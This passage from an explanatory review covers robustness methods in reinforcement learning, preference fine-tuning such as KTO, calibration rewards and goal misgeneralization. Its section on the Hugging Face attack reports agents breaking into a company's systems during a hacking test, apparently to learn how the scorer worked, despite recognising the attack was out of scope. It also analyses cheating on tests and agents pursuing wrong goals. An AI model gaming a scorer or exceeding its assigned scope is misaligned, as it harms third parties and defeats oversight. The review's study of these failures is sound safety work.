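Narrow testing is also common in the rest of reinforcement learning. Wibowo and colleagues sorted a selection of studies by what each one changed. None of the studies tested a change in how the agent observes its surroundings or in how its hardware carries out a trained policy.

### Training on many versions of the world

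An engineer who worries that a robot will slip on waxed floors can include some in the simulator. Domain randomisation varies conditions like this systematically by drawing the simulator's settings at random from fixed ranges at the start of each training episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots this way in *RobustRLlib*, varying gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% in either direction. The agent learns the policy with the best average return across all these settings.

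Adversarial training uses an opponent, rather than chance, to choose the disturbances a robot trains on. In one version, a second agent pushes the robot with a limited force, such as 5 newtons on one foot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two agents take turns learning, so the pushes concentrate on the robot's current weaknesses. In another version, the opponent distorts what the robot observes. Both versions search for the policy that performs best against the worst opponent, much as solving a robust Markov decision process means finding the policy that performs best under the worst model.

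Suppose the household robot can't tell whether a floor is waxed. Carrying the plates quickly earns a reward of 3 on a dry floor and −10 on a waxed one, and carrying them slowly earns 1 on either. If one training floor in ten is waxed, hurrying averages 1.7, so the robot learns to hurry. If one in five is waxed, hurrying averages only 0.4, so the robot learns to go slowly. An opponent that can choose the floor will always choose a waxed one when the robot hurries, so adversarial training produces a slow robot even if its owners never wax their floors.

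Domain randomisation and adversarial training both prepare an agent mainly for the kinds of change that someone thought to put in the simulator. A mechanism borrowed from cognitive science might have an advantage here, since a fear signal that follows surprise can respond to a hazard nobody listed. Testing this requires a direct comparison, but none of the baselines in the table used domain randomisation. One baseline, FNI-RL, trained against an adversary, but it also has a fear signal, so SAGE's lead over it can't show whether fear works better than adversarial training. Nine results are a small sample, and other experiments may include the comparison.

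### Robust methods under many kinds of shift

Engineers have begun to test their own robust methods more broadly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which a disturbance can affect the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. PPO's return on a simulated running robot fell quickly as random noise increased, especially if the agent had trained without noise.

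The specialised methods had weaknesses too. OMPO, which was designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's proportions did. But RSC, which breaks up misleading correlations in an agent's experience, did better than two other robust methods when a door's distance and the height of its handle changed together. One algorithm for safe learning even did better with disturbances than without them. However, Gu and colleagues left the disturbances on during training when they tested these methods, so their results show how well an agent learns with disturbances present, which is easier than handling a disturbance it has never met.

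Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on the normal version of each task, with no disturbances except those built into a method. They then froze the policies and tested them under 220 disturbances. On a scale where 0 and 100 stand for fixed reference returns, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest shifts, but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, where an owner would need the advantage most.

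The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A robust method usually modifies a standard algorithm, so Chen and colleagues could compare it with either that algorithm or the average of all six standard ones. In the table, online methods interact with their environment as they learn, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

| Kind of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
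|---|---|---|
| Online, with a modified learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, with a modified environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, with a modified learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, with modified data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, with futures generated by a learned model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

Methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead over the average standard algorithm, but most of that lead comes from starting with a good algorithm. For methods that modify the data, no gain remains after accounting for the starting algorithm. In the online comparison, two methods that train against distorted observations had about 5 million training steps, while PPO, the algorithm they modify, had 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original experiments had it, but the extra training may account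 for some of the gain.

A method's purpose did not reliably predict where it would work best. One designed to resist distorted observations also did best under disturbed actions, and domain randomisation did best under delays as well as changed dynamics. No method did well when several shifts came at once, and the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores. A high score also did not mean that a robot stayed within its limits. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, domain randomisation scored 99.6% for performance, but the arm exceeded its joint-strain budget in every episode.

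Neither benchmark appears to include a method presented as a copy of human or animal learning. The closest is RAMU, which applies a risk measure related to CVaR to an agent's uncertainty about its model. Chen and colleagues tested it only on their advanced robot tasks. Their software is public, so someone could add the missing methods. Robust Predictable Control would be a natural first choice, because Eysenbach and colleagues already tested it on similar simulated robots.

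### Luck, tuning and missing controls

Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different agents, because the network's starting weights and the agent's early exploration are random. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times each on a popular Atari benchmark, for which most papers had used only a few runs. They showed that average scores from so few runs could lead to different conclusions than a fuller analysis.

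Suppose an agent's return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20. With five runs of each of two agents, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 12.6, so a 10-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is 2.8, and the same lead is convincing. Many of the experiments on mechanisms borrowed from cognitive science used ten runs or fewer. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting interval estimates, as Chen and colleagues do, and averaging only the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. This average is useful for comparing typical performance, but it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, which matter most if a bad run can injure someone.

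Tuning can also make gains look larger or more general than they are. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and each measured score has a standard error of 3, the best one will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. Enough extra runs would remove this error, but they wouldn't help if the setting is better only under the shift that was tested. The gains from flexible fear may be limited in this way because it uses separate settings for each grid, and a designer can't tune a robot for a home it hasn't entered yet.

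Even a gain that is reliable and holds up under fair tuning may have nothing to do with biology. Researchers usually test a component by removing it, which changes several things at once. For example, removing an agent's fear system takes away its caution, its extra memory and its earlier training on where pain occurs. Any of these losses could explain a drop in performance.

### How to isolate the biological detail

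A better test would replace only the detail that comes from animals. For flexible fear, the detail is that the agent's own surprise sets the strength of its fear. An experimenter could record the strength of fear at every step of one run and impose the same sequence on an agent in another run. The second agent would be about as fearful overall, and its fear would still fade during training, but it wouldn't respond to the agent's own surprises. Psychologists call this a yoked control. They have used it to test whether control over shocks matters, by giving one animal exactly the shocks that another receives.

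If the yoked agent did as well as the original, surprise would be unnecessary, and an engineer could lower fear on a fixed schedule. Testing an agent with constant fear of the same average strength would show whether fear needs to fade. The experiment should also include a Q-learner with larger punishments and one with a standard cost constraint, because these are the simplest alternatives.

The experimenter should tune every agent by the same amount on one group of shifts, then fix the settings and test the agents on other kinds of shift. For example, the tuning could use moved goals and slippery squares, and the tests could use distorted observations and a larger map. Deciding the number of runs in advance would prevent anyone from stopping as soon as the results look good.

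It would also be worth training each agent with and without domain randomisation. Suppose after a shift, a plain agent scores 40, one with fear 60, one with randomisation 75, and one with both 76. Fear then adds 20 points to the plain agent but only 1 to the agent with randomisation, which is the one an engineer would build. If the agent with both scored 90 instead, the two methods would be dealing with different problems, which would be a good reason to use them together.

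### Familiar objects in unfamiliar problems

Psychologists who study animals have long worried that an animal may pass a test by using a shortcut. A rat that finds food might remember where the food is, or it might just follow the smell. They therefore design tasks in which the shortcut fails. The Animal-AI environment adapts such tasks to test artificial agents in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. An agent earns points by touching green and yellow spheres and has to avoid red ones.

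In a 2019 competition, the organisers told developers which objects could appear but kept the 300 tasks secret, so developers could not tune their agents on them. Some tasks only require the agent to walk up to a green sphere. Others hide the sphere behind a wall, so an agent that has learned to head for green patches has none to follow. In a detour task, the agent has to move away from the sphere to get around a barrier. These tasks test transfer more directly than added noise does, because the agent has to find a new solution with familiar objects.

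*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks. Most of the agents used deep reinforcement learning. The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation, but the agents did significantly worse on detours, hidden objects and working out where a reward must be by ruling out other places. Both groups did badly at using tools.

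Testing people was a useful check, because researchers sometimes assume that a task is easy for humans when it isn't. Voudouris and colleagues mention that children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10, although some birds can do it. But the comparison between children and agents doesn't show that the agents lacked a mechanism that children have. Six-year-olds have years of experience handling objects, and more varied training might have helped the agents as much as adding such a mechanism.

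*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena on the same 40 tasks. The models completed some of the simplest tasks and very few of the harder ones. They did worse than the children overall and never better than the ten best competition agents. Showing them a worked example made no notable difference.

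Those models are now two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The set-up also put them at a disadvantage. A model had to write a short script of moves and saw only one image, after the script finished, so it could turn past a sphere without noticing. It could also use at most 30 scripts per task, while the children and the other agents could react continuously. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that a test designed for humans can make an AI system look less or more capable than it is, a problem that researchers on animal behaviour have faced for decades.

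Newer results for language models measure how closely the models' judgements match people's, rather than how well the models handle untested conditions. *CogGym* (2026) compares 50 models with people on 258 experiments about common sense. On the written experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 93% when half of the participants were used to predict the other half. A model that agreed perfectly with people could still fail on a new problem, and a model that solved the problem might do so in a way no person would.

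Animal-AI would be a good environment for testing mechanisms borrowed from cognitive science, because the theories behind them predict which tasks an agent should fail as well as which it should pass. For example, an agent with a successor representation should adjust quickly when the reward spheres change in value, but not when a wall blocks its usual path. If it handled both changes equally well, something other than the successor representation would probably be responsible.

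### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

None of these tests targets the particular agent's flaws, but an opponent can study the agent first to find them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their program was not good at Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by creating situations in which KataGo made serious mistakes. Human experts could learn the method and win with it, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

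A test on ordinary games would have missed the weakness. If a program goes wrong in one position in a million, a tester who tries a thousand random positions has about a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake. But an opponent that knows how to reach such a position can do so in every game.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness in three ways. They tested a version of KataGo that had been trained on examples of the attack, trained another through nine rounds against an opponent that kept improving, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences worked well against known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained opponent. Training KataGo on examples had reduced the original attacker's win rate to zero, but a retrained version of that attacker won 92% of its games, and retraining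 it took only 8% as much computation as the defence had.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original, and people could easily counter them all. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays against its equal gains little from exploring strange positions. Go should be an easy game to defend, since its rules are fixed and an opponent can only make legal moves.

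Testing a borrowed mechanism in the same way would mean freezing the finished agent and then training a new opponent against it. Flexible fear has an obvious weakness that such an opponent could exploit. Since surprise makes the agent more fearful, once the robot has been hurt at a harmless doorway, an opponent could keep it from going through by repeatedly changing what happens nearby. An opponent trained to damage the robot would instead hurt it the same way every time, until its fear faded.

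## Do these methods reach agents built on language models?

The agents described so far navigated grids, played games or controlled simulated bodies. Most agents that companies deploy in 2026 are language models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and developers train them very differently.

### How a language-model agent learns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token.

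Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses y to each prompt x that maximise, on average:

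r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the current model's probability of writing the response, and π_ref is that probability before this stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For maths and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. They can train an agent the same way, by letting it use tools over many steps and checking the outcome.

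A language model has read about burns before it takes its first action, whereas a Q-learning robot that starts with all its values at zero learns about ovens by touching one. But Dupoux, LeCun and Malik point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that language models learn essentially nothing once deployed. A deployed model can still pick up facts from the text of its current task, much as networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning adapt through their memory, but its weights stay fixed. A fear signal that guides exploration could therefore affect users only by shaping the policy the model learns during training.

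This may be why the cognitive science methods that come closest to carrying over to language models change what the model optimises. A developer can alter a reward or a loss function without rebuilding the model.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. People compare an outcome z with a reference point z₀, such as what they already have:

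v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain

v(z) = −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

The numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. Winning $100 is worth about 58 on this scale, and losing $100 about −129. If we ignore how the theory treats probabilities, a typical person would risk $100 on a coin flip only if they could win about $250. This greater sensitivity to losses is called loss aversion.

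Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned the idea into a way of training language models, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It belongs to the same family as RLHF, which trains a model to match people's preferences. A common alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of responses in which one is better. KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad. For each response, it computes R = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the response has become during training, and minimises:

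λ_D · [1 − σ(β(R − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − R))] for a bad one

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reference point z₀ is the average amount by which the model has drifted from π_ref, which KTO estimates by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts.

Suppose training has made a good response about 150 times as likely, so that R = 5. With λ_D = 1, β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1, the loss falls from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.4. If the model has drifted so far that z₀ is also 5, the loss is still 0.5. The model can't lower the loss by drifting indiscriminately, so it has to learn what makes the response good.

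When GPT-4 judged the outputs, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the method and tested the resulting models on maths word problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | Maths score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
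| KTO with a straight line instead of the S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad responses counting twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good responses counting twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the curve, both taken from prospect theory, helped. But standard KTO has no loss aversion, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Counting bad responses twice as much as good ones, which is close to the human ratio of 2.25, lowered the reasoning score by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that extra weight on bad responses may still suit tasks such as preventing toxic text, which these benchmarks don't measure.

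The KTO paper also proves that DPO and PPO's standard loss fit its general definition of a "human-aware" loss. This resembles the convergence Gershman recommends looking for. Later researchers have built on KTO, for example to make reasoning models more factual in *MR-Align* (2025).

The psychology in KTO describes the person who judges the responses. It doesn't make the trained agent loss-averse when it acts, and the experiments didn't test whether the agent copes better with distribution shift. The S-curve could be a disadvantage for safety. It flattens at both ends, so KTO learns little from responses whose R is far from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects the model from mislabelled feedback but could make it ignore important examples that are hard to learn.

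### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) focuses training on the worst cases by adding CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, to RLHF. The language model writes a batch of responses, and a scoring model rates them. At first the language model learns from the whole batch, because the worst responses alone would give it too few successes to learn from. Training then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until only a chosen worst fraction remains.

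They trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to finish film reviews positively and to continue possibly offensive text without being toxic. On the most negative reviews, risk-averse training reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. Each figure comes from three runs that varied a lot, so the difference is only about twice its standard error. The improvements on two toxicity tasks were smaller but more consistent.

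The scoring model measured sentiment, not whether a review made sense. When one review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model continued by calling the acting fantastic, and the scoring model gave the result a good score.

A developer who trains this way has to choose the level of caution in advance. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model that lets the user set that level after training. A small network converts the chosen CVaR level into adjustments to some of the model's weights, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues pick the worst responses in a batch, many of which come from difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues instead consider the worst responses to each prompt and average over prompts, so a model could do well by their measure and still respond terribly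 to one rare prompt.

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 70 million parameters, which they trained at five levels of caution and tested at four levels in between. The method worked, at least as measured by a task that scores harmful responses, where higher is safer. The worst fifth of the model's responses scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level and 0.98 for an untrained model that received the level in its prompt.

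Adjustable caution brought little benefit on this task, however. A model trained only for the worst tenth of responses scored within 0.06 points of the adjustable one at all four levels, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Adjusting the level is useful only if caution has a drawback, such as less helpful answers, and the harm score doesn't measure one. Liu and colleagues got broadly similar results with another language model as the judge, but they acknowledge that automatic scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

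These methods draw little on cognitive science. Both teams took CVaR from engineering research on risk-averse agents, and neither based its design on the research that uses CVaR to describe anxious people.

### A reward for honest confidence

A model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no reason to admit doubt. Guessing costs nothing, and a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and changed the reward to:

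correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 1, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.4. If it reports 0.7, it averages 0.49. In general, a model that reports its true chance p of being right averages p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true confidence.

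The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty, another standard scoring rule, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on six other question sets, including maths, science and trivia. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

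| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Much of the gain in calibration disappeared on unfamiliar questions, but some remained. Ordinary training made calibration on those questions slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. An error of 0.21 would be serious for the household robot that should lift the plates only if it is at least 85% sure of success, because it might succeed only 69% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

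Damani and colleagues also tested whether the reward was necessary. When they prompted the model rewarded only for correct answers to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on the other questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.26 even when they told it to skip that reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward. The method comes from statistical decision theory, and its squared penalty, the Brier score, first appeared in a meteorology journal in 1950. Like Sandbrink and colleagues' network, the model learns to predict its own failures, but it outputs its confidence only after answering and doesn't use it to choose what to do. Damani and colleagues found that when the model answers the same question several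 times, weighting each answer by its confidence gives better results than a simple majority vote.

KTO, the two CVaR methods and the confidence reward have all been tested in experiments, but none of those experiments had a model act through tools over many steps. The confidence reward comes closest to what an agent needs when deciding whether to continue or ask for help. The agent's confidence would still have to be accurate about the effects of its actions, which can be much harder to check than an answer.

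### A plan for agents that keep learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik draw on cognitive science much more extensively. They want agents to go on learning after deployment, and they propose an architecture with three parts:

- System A learns by observation, as a baby does when it comes to recognise faces.
- System B learns by action, as a child does when it learns to walk.
- System M decides which kind of learning to use, and when.

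A language model already learns through a form of observation in pretraining and a form of action in RLHF. But engineers run these as separate stages and decide when to switch, whereas a child switches between watching and trying many times a day.

System M would take over the engineers' role. It would monitor signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, then open or close connections between the other systems and a memory of past events. If the household robot repeatedly failed to load a new dishwasher, its rising prediction errors might lead System M to stop the attempts and have the robot watch its owner. While the robot was charging, System M could disconnect the motors and replay the day's memories for further learning.

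Sandbrink and colleagues' network learned its metacontrol from practice, but Dupoux and colleagues propose to fix System M's rules in advance, as if evolution had set them. This makes it hard to get learning started, because System A needs useful experience from System B, System B needs a good picture of the world from System A, and System M needs reliable signals from both. They propose to imitate evolution with an outer process that searches for good starting states and good rules for System M. Each candidate would then learn during its own lifetime. The search could take a great deal of computation, because judging one candidate means running at least part of its lifetime.

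Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint that needs substantial further work. They cite demonstrations of separate pieces, such as replaying surprising memories more often or switching between quick responses and planning. These demonstrations make the proposal more plausible, but they don't show that a complete System M would work.

Learning after deployment would also complicate safety testing, because an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month after release than it did in testing. Testers could still examine System M's rules if those stayed fixed, but the rules wouldn't determine what the agent learned.

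### The case for machine metacognition

Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI systems are especially weak at it, and that improving it would make them more robust and safer. In their account of human wisdom, people have many rules of thumb, such as trusting experts and trusting their own judgement, and these often conflict. Metacognition helps people look for missing information, choose between the rules and reject conclusions that make no sense.

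By the same reasoning, an AI system that tracks the limits of its knowledge should be less confident in unfamiliar situations, and one that monitors its own performance should detect when a mistake is likely. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where the system stops and seeks outside confirmation if its confidence falls below a threshold. Training like Damani and colleagues' could make these checkpoints more reliable, but the remaining calibration error would still affect when the system stops.

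One proposal is to train a model separately in choosing a strategy and in carrying it out. The model might first learn to recognise when humility is appropriate, then learn to act humbly. Ordinary training scores the output, so a model can score well for bad reasons.

Johnson and colleagues report no experiment, so the gains are predictions. Their argument about mistakes is reasonable, since a system that notices its own errors can correct some of them. Their argument that wise machines would also have good aims is weaker. They suggest that AI with wise metacognition might care more about the common good, because people with it tend to. However, that is a correlation in people, who also have upbringings and consciences, and some of the theories of wisdom they draw on include concern for the common good in the definition. They admit that wise AI might differ from wise people in harmful ways.

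### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

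Greater robustness would not have addressed that failure. An agent that keeps pursuing a passing score when conditions change is robust by the usual definition, and more robustness could make it better at getting past obstacles. Better self-monitoring might not have helped much either, since the agents had already noticed that the attack was out of scope but lacked a reason to stop.

CVaR could supply one, but only if the reward includes a penalty for the harm. Suppose an honest attempt has a 60% chance of passing a test, and cheating always passes. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. An agent that maximises its average reward prefers cheating, which averages 1 rather than 0.6. An agent that considers only the worst fifth of outcomes prefers cheating even more strongly, because those outcomes average 1 for cheating and 0 for the honest attempt. Now suppose the developers catch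 5% of cheats and give each one they catch a reward of −5. Cheating still has the higher overall average, at 0.7, but its worst fifth of outcomes now averages −0.5. The honest attempt's worst fifth still averages 0, so the risk-averse agent chooses the honest attempt.

Calibration leaves the same gap, because a well-calibrated agent could correctly predict that an attack would succeed. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an agent that fails earns 0 if it admits the failure and −1 if it claims success with certainty. But an agent that cheats still earns the full 1 if it is certain the scorer will accept the cheat and the scorer does.

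## Does a more robust agent make a safer one?

Whether robustness makes an agent safer depends on what the agent does reliably. A household robot that copes with waxed floors drops fewer plates, and most owners would call it safer. But an agent that keeps cheating on a test no matter how its developers change the scorer is also robust.

### The case in favour

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue from the example of humans, the only known generally intelligent agents. Humans cope with conditions far outside their experience, usually explore without dying, understand what others mean, and cooperate. These abilities come from the brain's architecture and the way it learns, so engineers who copy the right parts might give a machine similar abilities.

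The roadmap uses DeepMind's 2018 framework, which divides technical safety into robustness, specification (getting the agent to do what people meant) and assurance (checking that it works as intended). Robustness here includes the agent's ability to fail gracefully, explore safely and track its own uncertainty. By that definition, work on most of the mechanisms borrowed from animals already counts as safety research.

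Kai Sandbrink, who built the agent that estimates its own control, gives a more specific reason in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Kai Sandbrink*. He wants AI systems to detect when they lack the information for a decision, so that they can ask a person or wait. He has also studied whether an agent can learn an internal reward that steers it towards safe exploration before it acts, because agents often exploit rewards that people write by hand. He says he is interested in developing safety applications more directly, so the profile describes an aim and not yet a result.

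The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them differs.

| Premise | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People cope with novelty | Shown | Children did better than trained agents on detours and hidden objects, though they had years of practice with objects |
| People explore cautiously | Plausible | The jellyfish experiment favours a withdrawal bias that fades, but didn't test whether it protects anyone |
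| Deployed agents meet novelty | Shown | Strong Go programs lost to strategies that playing against themselves hadn't prepared them for |
| Copying a human mechanism gives an agent the human ability | Plausible | Several mechanisms beat a plain baseline, mostly in small simulations |
| An agent can know when it is likely to fail | Shown, in narrow settings | A reward for honest confidence improved a language model's calibration, less so on unfamiliar questions |
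| Such an agent will ask a person at the right moment | Untested | The driving system SAGE handed control to an expert policy, not to a person |
| Fewer failures make the agent safer overall | Untested | The experiments measured failures at the intended task, not harm from pursuing a different one |

The conclusion rests mostly on the last two premises, which have the least evidence.

People aren't entirely reassuring models either. Mineault and colleagues discuss war, prejudice and how easily others manipulate us, and recommend copying selected abilities instead of whole minds. That reduces the risk of copying our vices, but an engineer who copies only our robustness also leaves out whatever makes most people use that robustness decently.

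### Which safety problems do the mechanisms address?

"Safety" covers at least five problems, and a mechanism that helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | Example | Mechanisms that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during learning | The robot breaks glasses while it learns to carry them | A separate fear system, separate values for pain, limits on costs |
| Failure under shift | It drops plates on a waxed floor | Weighing bad outcomes, using less information, memory, estimates of control |
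| Misspecified reward | Its reward counts dishes in the sink but not chips in them, so it throws them in | Set points, which limit how far it pursues one quantity |
| Wrong goal | The reward was right, but it learned to clear tables and takes the laptop too | Successor features, which let someone change the goal without retraining the skills |
| Misuse | A burglar tells it to pack the silver | None |

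Nearly all the measured gains concern the first two problems. The entries for misspecified rewards and wrong goals are possibilities inferred from how the mechanisms work. But a set point doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong quantity, and changing the goal requires someone to notice that it is wrong.

Robustness is a disadvantage when an agent is misused, because a robot that doesn't drop things is also more useful to a burglar. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that more capable systems are less likely to have random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands.

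A misspecified reward and a wrong goal can produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how much reward the agent earns for it. The robot that throws dishes has a misspecified reward and earns a high reward while throwing them, whereas the robot that takes the laptop has a wrong goal and would earn a low reward if its behaviour were still being scored.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately set up training so that agents would learn wrong goals. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on memorised moves. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

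The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same amount in training, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Some other goal must match the intended one in training and differ from it later. The training must also be varied enough to teach robust skills, because an agent without them would get stuck in a new level. So the variety that makes an agent's skills robust also lets the agent pursue the wrong goal competently.

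Agents learned other wrong goals in similar games. One agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless. Another agent trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer meant the agent to pursue lines or yellow things, which it could not have learned from its training.

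The CoinRun agent's policy and critic apparently learned different wrong goals. PPO trains both the policy, which acts, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, with the highest just before the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy ran straight through it all 114 times. Someone who monitored only the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

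More varied training helped a great deal, as long as it varied the right feature. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the target was cheese in one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location. Designers also have to suspect that position matters before they can decide to vary it.

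A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a score can overstate an agent's success. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead might come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also presents a method called ACE, which keeps learning in the new levels without any information about reward. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

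None of these experiments included a mechanism from cognitive science, but it's possible to work out what some of them would do:

- An estimate of control would report no problem, because every move the agent makes takes effect.
- CVaR would make the agent more careful about enemies and pits, which caused its worst returns in training.
- A signal based on surprise would react when the agent reached the end and got nothing. But that happens after the mistake, and only if something still supplies a reward. Nobody scores a robot in its owner's home.
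- A penalty on information could make matters worse. Looking for the coin pays off in only one training level in fifty when 2% of coins are in random places, so a compressed agent might keep ignoring it, much as the robot ignored the wet-floor light.

The prediction about compression would be easy to test, because the game and the training code are public.

These examples also give a reason to doubt that an uncertain agent will defer to people, since its uncertainty may not be about what people want. Sandbrink's network estimates whether its choices will take effect, and the calibrated language model estimates whether its answer is correct. The CoinRun agent could be justifiably certain that it will reach the end of the level, so to defer it would need to be uncertain about whether anyone wants it to do that.

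### When robustness adds to the harm

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, which causes accidents, because the capable agent can use its skills to bring about the outcomes its goal favours, however bad they are.

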